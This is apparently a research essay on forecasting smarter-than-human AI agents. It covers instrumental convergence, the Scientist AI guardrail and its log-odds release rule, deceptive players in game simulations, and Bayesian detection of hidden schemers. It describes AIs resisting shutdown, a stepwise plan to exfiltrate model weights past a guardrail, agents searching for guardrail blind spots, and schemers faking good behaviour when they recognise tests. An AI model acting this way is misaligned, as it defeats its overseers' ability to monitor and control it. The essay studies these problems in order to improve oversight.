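An agent can control x without being able to predict it far ahead, if it can observe x and adjust it at every step. When the agent measures x as 0.75 + d, it adds 2d to the next value, which cancels the growth of the error. If its measurements are accurate to one millionth, x will stay within about two millionths of 0.75 for as long as the agent keeps making these corrections. It never has to predict more than one step ahead. A cyclist stays upright in much the same way, by correcting each wobble as it happens.

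The predictor needs to know how often the agent can observe and act on the system, and how much each action can change it. Without that information, knowing that the weather is chaotic or that the agent is superintelligent is poor grounds for forecasting next month's rain.

### Noughts and crosses

Perfect play in noughts and crosses leads to a draw, so a game between a careful adult and another player should end in a draw, however intelligent the other player is. You may even be able to predict the other player's moves, at least when only one move avoids losing. Arbital makes this exception to Vingean uncertainty for domains that are both very simple and closed.

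The game has to be closed for the forecast to hold, because an agent may otherwise have options besides the game's legal moves. As Arbital points out, beating a person at noughts and crosses is a different problem if the agent can bribe or distract that person. Someone who forecasts a draw assumes that the agent can only place marks.

Intelligence can also be of little use when a problem is too hard. Arbital describes a perfectly flat landscape with a single peak that no amount of computing could find. The four-digit lock is a small example. If an agent has no clues to the code and can only try one number after another, 100 tries give it a 1% chance, however intelligent it is. If the lock clicked whenever a digit was right, anyone who noticed could open it in at most 40 tries. If the click were very faint, an agent clever enough to notice it would have a great advantage over one that wasn't.

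Many of the problems people want a capable agent to solve lie between these extremes. They leave room for improvement, and partial success gives some hint of how to do better, so a smarter agent should outperform a less intelligent one on them.

### Can you be surer of the means than of the end?

All the forecasts so far have started from a goal. Arbital suggests that you can sometimes predict an agent's methods with more confidence than its aims, because many different aims call for the same methods. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. The superconducting cables in the alien machine were one example.

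Travellers at an international airport are a more familiar example. You can't say where any one of them is going, but you can be almost certain that they have passports. If G stands for a possible goal and M for some means, then

P(M) = Σ<sub>G</sub> P(G) P(M | G).

Suppose an agent has one of ten equally likely goals, and it would use the same means, M, for nine of them. You could be 90% confident that it will use M, even though you would have only a 10% chance of guessing its goal.

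Safety researchers expect AIs with many different goals to try to keep running and to gain money, computing power and influence. Nearly any task goes better if the AI working on it isn't switched off halfway. According to Arbital, this forecast holds only if the system chooses its actions by their consequences and the means is among the actions it can consider. To protect itself from an off-switch, for example, an AI would have to know that it is a computer, that the switch exists, and that its goals would suffer if someone pressed it.

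The main objection is that a resource can be useful for a goal and still not be worth getting. An AI with a 99% chance of completing its task can gain at most one percentage point from extra computing power, so it has no reason to seek more if the effort or risk would outweigh that gain. It may also care about how it reaches its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles restrict the means in this way. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. On this view, the prediction depends on which ten goals the example lists. You will predict an agent that wants everything if the goals have no natural limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but not if they are modest tasks.

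Modest goals can still call for some of the same means as ambitious ones. An AI on an errand needs to keep running until the errand is done, and staying on may have no downside for it. Designers can't easily rule out these means one at a time because, according to Arbital, a powerful agent that can't use one strategy will probably turn to the most similar one still available.

An agent's goals support some forecasts better than others. They give you reason to expect the agent to keep itself running for the length of its task if that takes little effort. They give you much less reason to expect it to keep gathering resources without limit, which depends on what the goal is and how hard the resources are to get. In chess, for example, extra pieces help with almost any plan, so you can predict that a player will usually capture an undefended piece. But a strong player will give up a queen to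 force checkmate, and stronger players are better at recognizing when they don't need the extra material.

The late version of o3 may be a real case where the means is easier to identify than the end. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Their test can't be used to tell the two apart, but this doesn't matter for prediction while a grader is scoring the answers, because both models will try to please it. Once the grader no longer has power over them, the second model has no reason to keep pleasing it, and you would have to know that model's other aim to predict what it will do.

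## Must a world model describe superhuman AI only by its goals?

A machine that has to predict smarter machines may be no better than people at following their reasoning, so it may have to predict them from their goals. This matters especially for Scientist AI, because its designers want to use its forecasts to keep more dangerous AIs in check.

### How Scientist AI works

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide the system into two parts. A world model proposes causal theories to explain its data. An inference machine, a neural network, uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

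The system doesn't commit itself to one theory. It gives each theory a posterior probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

P(theory) is the prior, which halves for every extra bit needed to state the theory. A theory that takes 10 more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable, so it must make the data 1,024 times more probable to end up equally probable. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the theories' answers, giving more weight to the more probable theories. If two equally probable theories put the chance that a drug damages the liver at 0% and 40%, the answer should be 20%.

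*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version. The part that answers questions, called the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer suggests further statements that bear on the answer, like the steps of an argument. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and averages over the possibilities.

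Most of Scientist AI's training data would be text people have written, much of it false. A language model learns to continue such text, whereas Scientist AI would learn from records of the form "someone claimed X", including who said it, where and when. If someone writes on a Flat Earth website that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the system can learn that they wrote it without treating the claim as true. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved results would enter the data as facts about the world.

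For every claim in a record, the Explainer has to consider that somebody may have made it because it is true. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system would not come to believe the Earth is flat just because many people said so, but would find a better explanation for their claim in their psychology and culture.

An AI's remarks about its own plans would also enter the data as things the AI said. The system could estimate how likely the AI was to say them if it had some other plan. But Bengio and colleagues class an agent's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor can only assign them probabilities.

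### Why it has to predict other AIs

If AIs run companies and do research, forecasts about the economy or medicine will depend on what those AIs do. Two of the uses that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI involve other AIs more directly. As a guardrail, it would block an AI's proposed actions if they seemed too likely to cause harm, and whether an action causes harm often depends on what the AI does next. It would also help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, so it would have to answer questions about agents that don't exist yet.

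Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that a system can predict agents without being an agent itself. The Predictor could forecast another AI's planning and deception as it forecasts the weather, provided that its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. This training would help keep the Predictor from having goals of its own, but it leaves open how well the Predictor could predict an AI much smarter than itself.

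### The argument that only goals are left

There is a simple argument that the world model would have to fall back on goals:

1. Some of the agents it has to model out-think it, so it can't find their plans by asking what it would do in their place.
2. Reproducing their reasoning step by step takes more computing than it has.
3. If it can neither match an agent's reasoning nor reproduce it, it has nothing left to use except a goal-based model.

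The first premise applies Vinge's Principle to a machine. The second concerns how much computation is needed, and would not hold for an ideal reasoner. In the 2026 paper, a causal model works like a computer program that can calculate any variable from its causes, and such a model could include another AI's code. An ideal reasoner that knew an AI's code, its inputs and any random numbers it used could deduce the AI's next action without knowing its goals, however intelligent the AI was.

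No real system could do all these calculations. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to approach the ideal probabilities as it gets more computing power, but their safety guarantee doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A wrong forecast about an AI whose reasoning the Predictor couldn't follow might well be such a mistake.

### Chemistry in place of quantum physics

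Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 why limited computing would push the system towards theories that take less computation to use. A theory's posterior probability depends on how probable the theory makes the data, which in practice the inference machine has to estimate. A very detailed theory usually gives high probability to only a few possible observations, and with limited computing the inference machine will often fail to work out which ones. It then underestimates how well the theory fits the data, so the theory loses posterior probability even if it is true.

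Quantum physics, for example, is more general and more accurate than chemistry, but for a large molecule its calculations are too long for any computer to finish. A system with limited computing power would therefore rely more on the approximate rules of chemistry, which take less computation. For living things, it would rely on biology instead of chemistry for the same reason. Even a short theory can take a lot of computation to use. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network.

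The same could happen to theories about an agent. Suppose the player in the earlier example, who won 18 games out of 20 with no draws, is a chess program. One theory gives the exact code of the program and its opponents, and running that code would produce exactly these results. Another theory is only that the program wants to win and does so 90% of the time, which gives this series of results a probability of about 0.0015.

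If both theories have the same prior, a predictor that can run the code should favour the detailed theory by about 670 to 1. If the predictor can't run the code, it may have to treat each result as a coin toss, which gives the series a probability of about one in a million under the detailed theory. It will then favour the goal-based theory by about 1,600 to 1.

Chemistry describes the real parts of a molecule, its atoms and bonds, in less detail than physics does, without referring to goals. So the argument about compute shows that a predictor with limited compute needs theories that take little of it, but it doesn't show that the best such theory of an agent leaves out everything about how the agent works.

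A theory that takes little computation may also work for only some questions. For example, a chess program's goal doesn't help predict a breakdown, because that requires a description of the hardware. Scientist AI could use both descriptions, just as physics and chemistry can coexist in one causal model in the 2026 paper.

### A predictor as capable as the agent

The argument fails at its first premise if the predictor is as smart as the agent. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it. Such a guardrail could itself search for the AI's possible plans, as well as reason from the AI's goals.

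Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a guardrail trained with much less computing and data might be less intelligent than the AI, which could then outsmart it. Bengio agreed, but thought that a guardrail would need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. Later in the interview, he criticised today's small monitors because an agent smarter than its monitor might find a loophole.

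These remarks are consistent only if predicting harm takes a narrower kind of intelligence than the agent's. That may be true of some harms, such as giving someone a recipe for a poison. It is less likely with a change to a large program, because a reviewer who understands the program less well than its author can miss what the change is for.

Wiblin estimated that adding an equally capable guardrail would double computing costs, and Bengio said this was roughly right. A company might accept that for one AI, but a world model may have to forecast the combined effects of millions of AIs working at once. Even if it were as smart as any one of them, it couldn't reproduce all their reasoning. Similarly, a grandmaster forecasting a thousand games between other grandmasters couldn't work out every move, and would probably predict the results from the players' ratings.

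Being as capable as an agent also isn't enough to predict exactly what it will do. Two equally strong chess players can surprise each other, and an agent no smarter than the predictor may know something the predictor doesn't, such as the code to a lock.

### Running a copy of the agent

A predictor can sometimes run an agent's program without understanding it. Somebody with Deep Blue's program and hardware could run a second Deep Blue and get the same moves, apart from the effects of randomness, though nobody could run a copy of Kasparov. The copy needs only as much computing as the original, so a developer who can run an AI once can often run it twice, and the second premise is sometimes false.

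The Scientist AI proposal leaves some room for describing an AI by more than its goals. Bengio and colleagues say that a theory could include all the parameters of a specialised neural network, but they consider this a last resort because the theory would be very long. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each would add up to 16 billion bits, and each bit halves the theory's prior. The penalty would be much smaller if the network were already in the data, since the theory could then refer to it.

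You can predict what an agent will do next by running a copy of it, if you know what the agent is about to see. To forecast a month of its work, you would have to supply everything it will see during that month, including replies from people and other AIs. If you got an early reply wrong, the copy might then behave completely differently from the original. The forecast would also take a month to produce, unless you had faster hardware.

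Knowing the agent's actions also doesn't tell you what they will lead to. A copy of Deep Blue would give you the next move, but you would have to play out the rest of the game to see whether Deep Blue wins. In chess, you could do this with a good program playing the other side. For an action in the real world, you would need a model of everything it affects.

You also need access to the program, which you won't have if the agent belongs to a rival company or nobody has built it yet. And an agent that can tell it is running in a simulation might behave differently than it would outside one.

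### Facts about access, training and past behaviour

A predictor that can neither match an agent's reasoning nor copy its program may still know a good deal about the agent besides its goals. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an agent's intelligence from its affordances, meaning what it is able to do in the world. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Similarly, if an AI has no money and no contact with anyone outside its computer, you can predict that it won't buy anything today, whatever its goals and however intelligent it is.

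To use facts about an agent's limits, you have to know all the ways it could get round them. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still influence the people who operate it. They also doubt that restricting an AI to the internet would limit it much, since hackers do a great deal of damage online and the head of an organisation could do the whole job remotely.

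An agent's training and past behaviour are evidence about its goals, abilities and habits. In the experiments on o3, for example, knowing what the model believed about its grader made its behaviour much easier to predict. But past behaviour may be consistent with more than one goal. In that case, Scientist AI's preference for short theories could make it too confident.

Suppose an AI has followed its instructions in all 1,000 tasks on record, and people monitored every task. One theory is that it always follows instructions, and another is that it does so only when someone is monitoring it. Both theories predict the record perfectly, so the data can't change their relative probabilities. If the second theory takes 10 more bits to state, it will still be 1,024 times less probable after the 1,000 tasks, even though none of them tested what the AI does when unmonitored.

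Critics of Scientist AI make a more general version of this objection, arguing that a system can't tell causes from correlations just by observing the world and has to act in it. The 2025 plan partly answers them, because the system would propose experiments for people to run and learn from the results. Here, people could leave some tasks unmonitored and see what the AI does. The experiment would be less informative if the AI could recognise it as a test, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems already recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

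### Judging an action that the agent has proposed

The agent submits each action to a guardrail for approval, so the guardrail doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next. LawZero gives an example in which the action is to release one of the Predictor's answers. A user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing this figure, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause harm, and how likely the same harm is if it doesn't answer. It finds a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause harm, which is far too high, so it withholds the answer. A guardrail could run the same check on an action proposed by another AI.

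Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the code to a four-digit lock may take 10,000 tries, but checking a code that somebody gives you takes only one. In the water-tank example, the parent program was too slow to find a proof but could have checked one.

Some actions come without a proof that they are good. Professional commentators saw AlphaGo's move 37 and still thought it was a mistake. Judging a move like that takes nearly as much skill as finding it.

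A step can also look harmless because the harm depends on later steps. Suppose an AI wants to smuggle a copy of itself out of a company's network. It opens an online storage account, writes a program to back up large files, and asks for access to the server that holds its own parameters. An engineer might have good reasons to do each of these things. To see the danger, the guardrail has to consider what plan the step might belong to:

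P(harm | action) = Σ<sub>plans</sub> P(plan | action) P(harm | plan).

The guardrail can estimate P(plan | action) partly from the AI's possible goals. This works well if a step is useful only for a harmful plan. But many steps, like getting a passport or opening a storage account, are useful for almost any plan. Suppose the guardrail assigns a 1% probability to the AI having a harmful plan. If AIs with harmless plans would open a storage account just as often as AIs with harmful ones, that probability should still be 1% after the AI opens one. The sum over plans also leaves out any plan that the guardrail hasn't identified.

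Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to answer every query as a fresh instance, with no memory of earlier ones, so that it doesn't develop goals of its own. The guardrail could therefore connect the storage account with the request for server access only if the second query included a record of the first action.

An agent much smarter than the guardrail could also look for actions that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio compared this to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. Suppose a guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and the agent can predict its verdicts. If the agent privately considers 10,000 different harmful actions, and the guardrail's mistakes are independent of one another, there is a 63% chance that the agent will find at least one that the guardrail would approve. So an error rate measured on ordinary actions may be a very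 poor guide to how often the guardrail misjudges actions that the agent has picked.

Bengio suggested two remedies in his interview with 80,000 Hours. One is for the guardrail to estimate the error in its own probabilities and reject an action when they are unreliable. The other is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as a single network, so that training never pushes the agent towards actions for which the guardrail's probabilities are uncertain. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect.

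Joint training doesn't help with an AI that someone else built, and a guardrail may not recognise when it can't understand a plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that more research was needed to know whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. They expected stronger guarantees to also require limits on the agent's design.

### Goals with partial mechanisms

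You can also know part of how an agent works and use its goals to predict the rest. For example, Leela's developers can predict its needless draws against weak players because they know how strong an opponent its play is suited to. They couldn't predict these draws from only Leela's goal of winning and its strength, but they don't need to follow its search either.

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI's theories to take a similar form. The prior favours a world model made of many small mechanisms, each linking a few causes to an effect. An agent's goal could be one of these causes, alongside its budget, permissions and habits.

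Suppose you want to know whether an AI will finish a project by Friday. You would give it a 95% chance based on its goal and record, provided its computing budget lasts. But there is a 30% chance that the budget will run out on Wednesday, which would leave the AI only a 10% chance of finishing. The forecast should therefore be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. You can account for the budget this way without knowing how the AI plans its work.

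Some mechanisms are more reliable than others for predicting a smarter agent. A limit on its computing power will hold unless it finds a way to get more. A habit may disappear when developers retrain the agent, as when a new network changed how Leela played at knight odds, or when the agent notices that the habit puts it at a disadvantage.

The argument for necessity therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a predictor with limited computing power needs a coarse description of whatever reasoning it can't follow or reproduce. A goal-based model is often the best available description of that part of the agent, but the world model can still include everything else the predictor knows about the agent.

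### Opponents who think one level deeper

A predictor may have a list of possible descriptions of an agent, none of which is right. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in games where players model each other's thinking, and ranks the players by how many levels of that thinking they can represent. The simplest players don't model anyone. Players at level 0 assume that their opponent is one of these simple players, players at level 1 assume that their opponent is at level 0, and so on.

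Players can't correctly model an opponent who thinks more levels deep than they do, because they would have to represent the opponent's model of them, which leads to a paradox of self-reference. In this scheme, they can't correctly model an opponent at their own level either, because they model everyone as at least one level shallower than themselves. A guardrail with the same depth as the AI it guards would therefore still underestimate the AI's depth.

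Alon and colleagues simulated a 12-round game in which a sender and a receiver split a sum of money. In each round, the sender offers the receiver a share in multiples of 10%. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The level-0 receiver considers three kinds of simple sender. One makes random offers, and the other two try to keep as much as they can but raise a low offer if the receiver refuses it. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve its later offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

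A level-1 sender can exploit this. It starts with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. Depending on its type, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

A random sender is equally likely to make any particular series of offers, so the receiver doesn't become suspicious. Yet a random sender would make 11 offers in a row of 10% or less only about seven times in a billion. The receiver doesn't account for this because it only compares the three explanations on its list and doesn't test whether all three might be wrong.

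Alon and colleagues recommend adding that question. Their receiver simulates how each kind of sender on its list would behave, then checks whether the actual offers look typical of that kind. It does this partly by measuring how well the offers compress, since repetitive offers compress more than random ones. It also checks whether its total winnings are within the range it would expect. It permanently rules out any kind that fails either check. If none is left, it concludes that it is facing someone it can't model and switches to a defensive policy.

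The right defence depends on the game. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, Alon and colleagues recommend assuming that the opponent will do whatever hurts you most, and choosing the action with the best worst case. This model is purely goal-based, since it gives the opponent a goal and unlimited skill but no particular way of thinking. In the money game, where both players can gain, the receiver instead refuses every later offer, which costs the receiver money too but makes cheating less attractive.

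The sender in these simulations knew exactly how the checks worked. It still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers more and make some larger. With one pair of settings, this cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

Stricter checks sometimes flagged a sender that was actually random, and the receiver then refused money it should have taken. No single setting was best against every kind of sender, and some settings cut the receiver's winnings by more than half against one of the deceptive senders. The receiver can also raise a false alarm if its model of the simple senders is slightly wrong, or if an opponent is more generous than it expected.

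A guardrail could use the same method by rejecting an AI's actions when its behaviour no longer fits any of the guardrail's theories. The threat would deter the AI only if it needed the guardrail's approval, as the sender needs the receiver to accept. The method also depends on some warning, and Alon and colleagues mention an opponent that behaves well until the last moment and then betrays you. In a game of 12 small payments, you would lose little if the betrayal came in the last round, but one harmful action by an AI might do irreversible damage.

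## What happens to risk estimates when an agent is credited with great power?

A world model that describes an AI by its goals may assume the AI will achieve them. That may be roughly right for a very capable AI. But if the model overstates the AI's power or gets its goals wrong, a guardrail that relies on the model can badly overestimate or underestimate risk.

### A wrong goal matters more with more power

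As an illustration, take a quantity that would follow a bell curve if nobody were steering it, and an agent that you think wants it to be high. If you credit the agent with n bits of optimization power, you expect an outcome in the top 2<sup>-n</sup> of the curve. The median of those outcomes is the point with 2<sup>-(n+1)</sup> of the curve above it. Now suppose the agent really wants the quantity to be low, and is as powerful as you thought. In standard deviations from the average:

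| Optimization power | Median you predict | Actual median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.7 | –0.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 bits | 3.3 | –3.3 | 6.6 |
| 20 bits | 4.9 | –4.9 | 9.8 |

Someone who ignored the agent and predicted the average would be wrong by only half as much.

The effect on a risk estimate is larger still. Suppose it would be a disaster if the quantity fell more than 3 standard deviations below average, which happens by chance about once in 740 times, and you are 90% sure that the agent is pushing the quantity up. If the agent has 1 bit of power, your estimated risk of disaster is about 0.03%, because even an agent pushing down would rarely get that far. At 5 bits the risk is 0.4%. At 10 bits it is 10%, the probability that you have the goal backwards, because an agent that powerful is certain to cause the disaster if it is pushing down and certain to avoid it otherwise.

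It may seem hard to get a goal exactly backwards after watching an agent for a long time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't rule it out. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so the person's behaviour is p(R). Now define –p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

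(–p)(–R) = p(R),

so someone who wants the opposite of everything, and plans backwards, behaves in exactly the same way. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that you know what the person would do in every situation. A preference for simple theories doesn't help much either, since the reversed description is longer by little more than two minus signs. Some absurd descriptions are simpler than the sensible one, such as a planner that ignores the person's wants and just produces the observed behaviour.

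Someone who loses a hundred chess games in a row to beginners may be very bad at chess, or may be trying to lose and very good at it. Either way, you would predict another loss. But if the player becomes more capable, they will start to win only if winning was their goal. So a mistake about an agent's goal may not affect your forecasts until the agent becomes powerful.

When several explanations fit an agent's behavior equally well, you can choose between them by assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants, so that its usual results are probably its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumption about the planner or the goal is necessary, and that it can't come from observation alone. But if you infer an agent's goal by assuming that it is capable, you can't count its success at that goal as independent evidence of its capability.

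### When the forecast no longer depends on the action

As in the toxin example, Scientist AI's guardrail compares the risk of harm with and without the release of an answer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 – p)),

and the guardrail withholds the answer if

logit P(harm | release) – logit P(harm | withhold) ≥ α,

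where α is a threshold that the designers choose. They assume that withholding is the safe option, which would not be true of, say, a warning about a fire.

Suppose α is 1. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 3.0 and the guardrail withholds the answer. But the guardrail would release an answer that raises the probability from 95% to 96%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.23, even though releasing it removes a fifth of the remaining chance of avoiding harm.

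When harm is already likely, even a dangerous answer can't raise its probability by much. This is a difficulty even though log-odds give a percentage point more weight near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of causing the harm in cases where it wouldn't otherwise happen. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds by 3.1 if the risk without it is 0.1%, but by only 0.02 if that risk is 95%. With α at 1, an answer would need a 0.17% chance of causing harm to trigger the guardrail in the first situation and about a 62% chance in the second.

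The rule also ignores changes very close to certainty. To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. If ε were 0.001, a rise from 99.9% to 99.99% would not count.

In the extreme case, the world model represents an AI as so powerful that it will cause the harm whatever anyone does. The two forecasts are then equal, and the guardrail releases everything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if the system's outputs can't influence the harm, the measured risk is zero and no version of their Predictor counts as dangerous. This is reasonable if the AI really is unstoppable, since withholding an answer would protect nobody. But if the model overestimates the AI's power, the guardrail may release the one answer the AI needed to cause the harm.

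In an appendix to the same paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that modelling a malicious agent makes the system more cautious. If the evidence supports the existence of such an agent, an honest model will assign a high probability to the harms that agent would cause. They expect this to push the guardrail towards withholding, but whether it does depends on why the harm is likely.

Suppose that releasing an answer raises the risk of harm from 0.1% to 2% if there is no malicious agent. In one version of the world model, a malicious agent would need the answer, so if there is such an agent, releasing the answer raises the risk from 1% to 50%. In another version, a malicious agent would succeed 99% of the time with or without the answer. The table shows how much releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm.

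| Probability of a malicious agent | If it needs the answer | If it succeeds regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 0.04 |

A higher probability of a malicious agent makes the guardrail stricter if the agent needs the answer to succeed, as the paper argues, but more lenient if the agent would succeed anyway. In the second case, with α at 1, the guardrail would release the answer once that probability reached 10%, though it would withhold the same answer if the agent were left out of the estimate. The claim in the appendix therefore holds when the model predicts that the agent's success depends on what the system releases.

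The paper sets a separate threshold for the whole system, A<sub>safe</sub>, which limits how far the entire series of guarded releases may raise the log-odds of harm compared with never answering anything. Small rises can add up. If α were 0.1, the guardrail would pass a hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.05. If those rises simply added together, they could take a risk of 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say a real design would have to show how the rises combine, perhaps by giving each release a share of a fixed budget. But the system-level test also measures a rise in log-odds, so it too detects almost nothing when the model assigns harm a probability near 1 whether or not the system answers.

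A guardrail could instead reject any action after which the total probability of harm is above a fixed limit. If its world model included an unstoppable agent, it would reject every action, including harmless ones. Neither rule distinguishes a dangerous action from a safe one if the forecast is the same for both.

### When good behaviour stops counting as evidence

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that an AI is a hidden schemer, which has a harmful goal and behaves well only to avoid discovery. For illustration, credit the schemer with enough skill to behave well every time you check, and suppose that a benign AI does so 99% of the time, because it makes occasional mistakes. You check the AI 100 times and find nothing wrong. A schemer was certain to produce this record, while a benign AI had a probability of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 0.37, of doing so. Your suspicion should therefore rise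 to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.37) = 0.027,

or 2.7%. After about 460 clean checks, you should think the AI more likely to be a schemer than not. Yet a single visible mistake would clear it completely, since on this theory the schemer never makes one.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends on how much skill you assume the schemer has. If a schemer would slip as often as a benign AI, perhaps by making harmless mistakes on purpose, the 100 clean checks are no evidence either way and your suspicion stays at 1%. If it would slip 2% of the time, the same record lowers your suspicion to 0.4%, and if it would slip 5% of the time, to 0.02%. So you can't judge whether good behaviour is reassuring without some idea of how well the AI could fake it.

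To tell a schemer from a benign AI, you need observations that one is more likely to produce than the other, such as the result of a check that the AI doesn't recognise as a check. Suppose a schemer would misbehave 20% of the time when it thought nobody was watching, and would recognise half of your hidden checks. It would then pass each check with probability 0.9, compared with 0.99 for a benign AI. If the AI passed 30 such checks, your estimate of the probability that it was a schemer would fall from 2.7% to about 0.16%. But if you assumed a schemer would recognise every check, passing them would never lower your estimate.

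You can also test the skills that the deception would need. An AI is less likely to be a perfect schemer if it can't tell tests from ordinary use in a direct trial, or if it contradicts its own cover story when it has to keep one up for several days. It might be hiding these skills too, but that would take still more skill, so that theory has a lower prior probability. Other useful evidence, such as which behaviour its training rewarded or records of computing time kept on machines it can't reach, doesn't depend on what the AI chooses to show.

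### Crediting an agent with too little power

The opposite mistake, crediting an agent with too little power, makes real danger look improbable. If, in the bell curve example, it would be a disaster for the quantity to rise more than 4 standard deviations above average, chance alone would cause the disaster about once in 32,000 times. An agent that pushes the quantity up with 5 bits of power makes the disaster 32 times as likely, but the probability is still only 0.1%. With 10 bits it is 3%, and with 15 bits the disaster is certain. If you credited the agent with 5 bits when it had 15, your estimate would be too low by a factor of about 1,000.

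A powerful agent can make many unlikely things happen together, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will miss this. An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much the independence assumption matters, though it concerns a guardrail's errors rather than an agent's actions. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before a certain large harm could occur. If 1% of possible guardrails would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>-20,000</sup>. They give this figure only for a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. If instead one guardrail in a thousand had a single misconception that caused all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be at least 0.001.

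Under the log-odds rule, crediting an agent with far too little power can have the same result as crediting it with far too much. A guardrail estimates almost no rise in risk from releasing an answer if it rates the AI as too weak to use the answer or strong enough to win without it. It is most likely to withhold the answer if it rates the AI as strong enough to use the answer but not strong enough to win without it.

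### Averaging over goals and abilities

One remedy is to keep several descriptions of the agent and weight each by how well it has predicted the agent's behaviour so far. Robotics researchers have done this for people walking near robots. They use the noisy-rational model, in which a person usually moves towards a goal and the number β measures how reliably they do so.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how far the robot should rely on its model of the person. If the person does what the model predicts, the robot raises its estimate of β and makes narrower forecasts. If not, it lowers the estimate and allows for a wider range of movements. For example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to β being 0.05 or 10, and moving towards the goal is worth 1 more to the person than moving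 away. After a single step away, the probability that β is 10 falls from one half to about 1 in 10,000.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed them with a simulated drone that had to fly past. In some of the walks, the person stepped round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. A drone with β fixed at 10 kept predicting that the person would go straight ahead, so it did not change course and came dangerously close. A drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner than drones with β fixed at 10 or at 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, updating made little difference to safety. When they walked to a goal that wasn't on the list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

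The goal can also be uncertain. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, give a probability to every combination of a goal and a value of β, and update it by Bayes' rule after each movement. A robot in a grocery shop might treat every item on the shelves as a possible goal. To forecast where a shopper will go, the program draws many of these combinations according to their probabilities and simulates a walk for each. Because it runs the simulations in parallel on a graphics processor, it can make new forecasts 125 times a second.

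For a powerful agent, unlikely combinations of goal and power can matter most. In the bell-curve example where a disaster lies 3 standard deviations below average, suppose you are 90% sure that the agent is pushing up, and think it equally likely to have 1 bit of power or 10 bits, whichever way it pushes. The average risk is then 5%, almost all of it from the 5% chance that the agent has 10 bits and is pushing down. A predictor that saved computation by considering only the most likely goal would estimate the risk as zero.

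The robots' way of handling surprises also has a weakness when the agent is more capable than a pedestrian. When no goal on its list fits a person's movements, the robot infers a low β and predicts nearly random movement. This is sensible near a pedestrian, because the robot then leaves more room. But a capable agent with an unlisted goal isn't random. In the bell-curve example, treating it as random would cut your estimate of the risk to about 0.1%, just when you had learned that you didn't understand the agent. The deceptive senders in Alon and colleagues' game gained by appearing random in this way. A predictor of powerful agents therefore needs another fallback model, one that assumes the agent is capable and its goal is unknown.

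### Using the most cautious plausible theory

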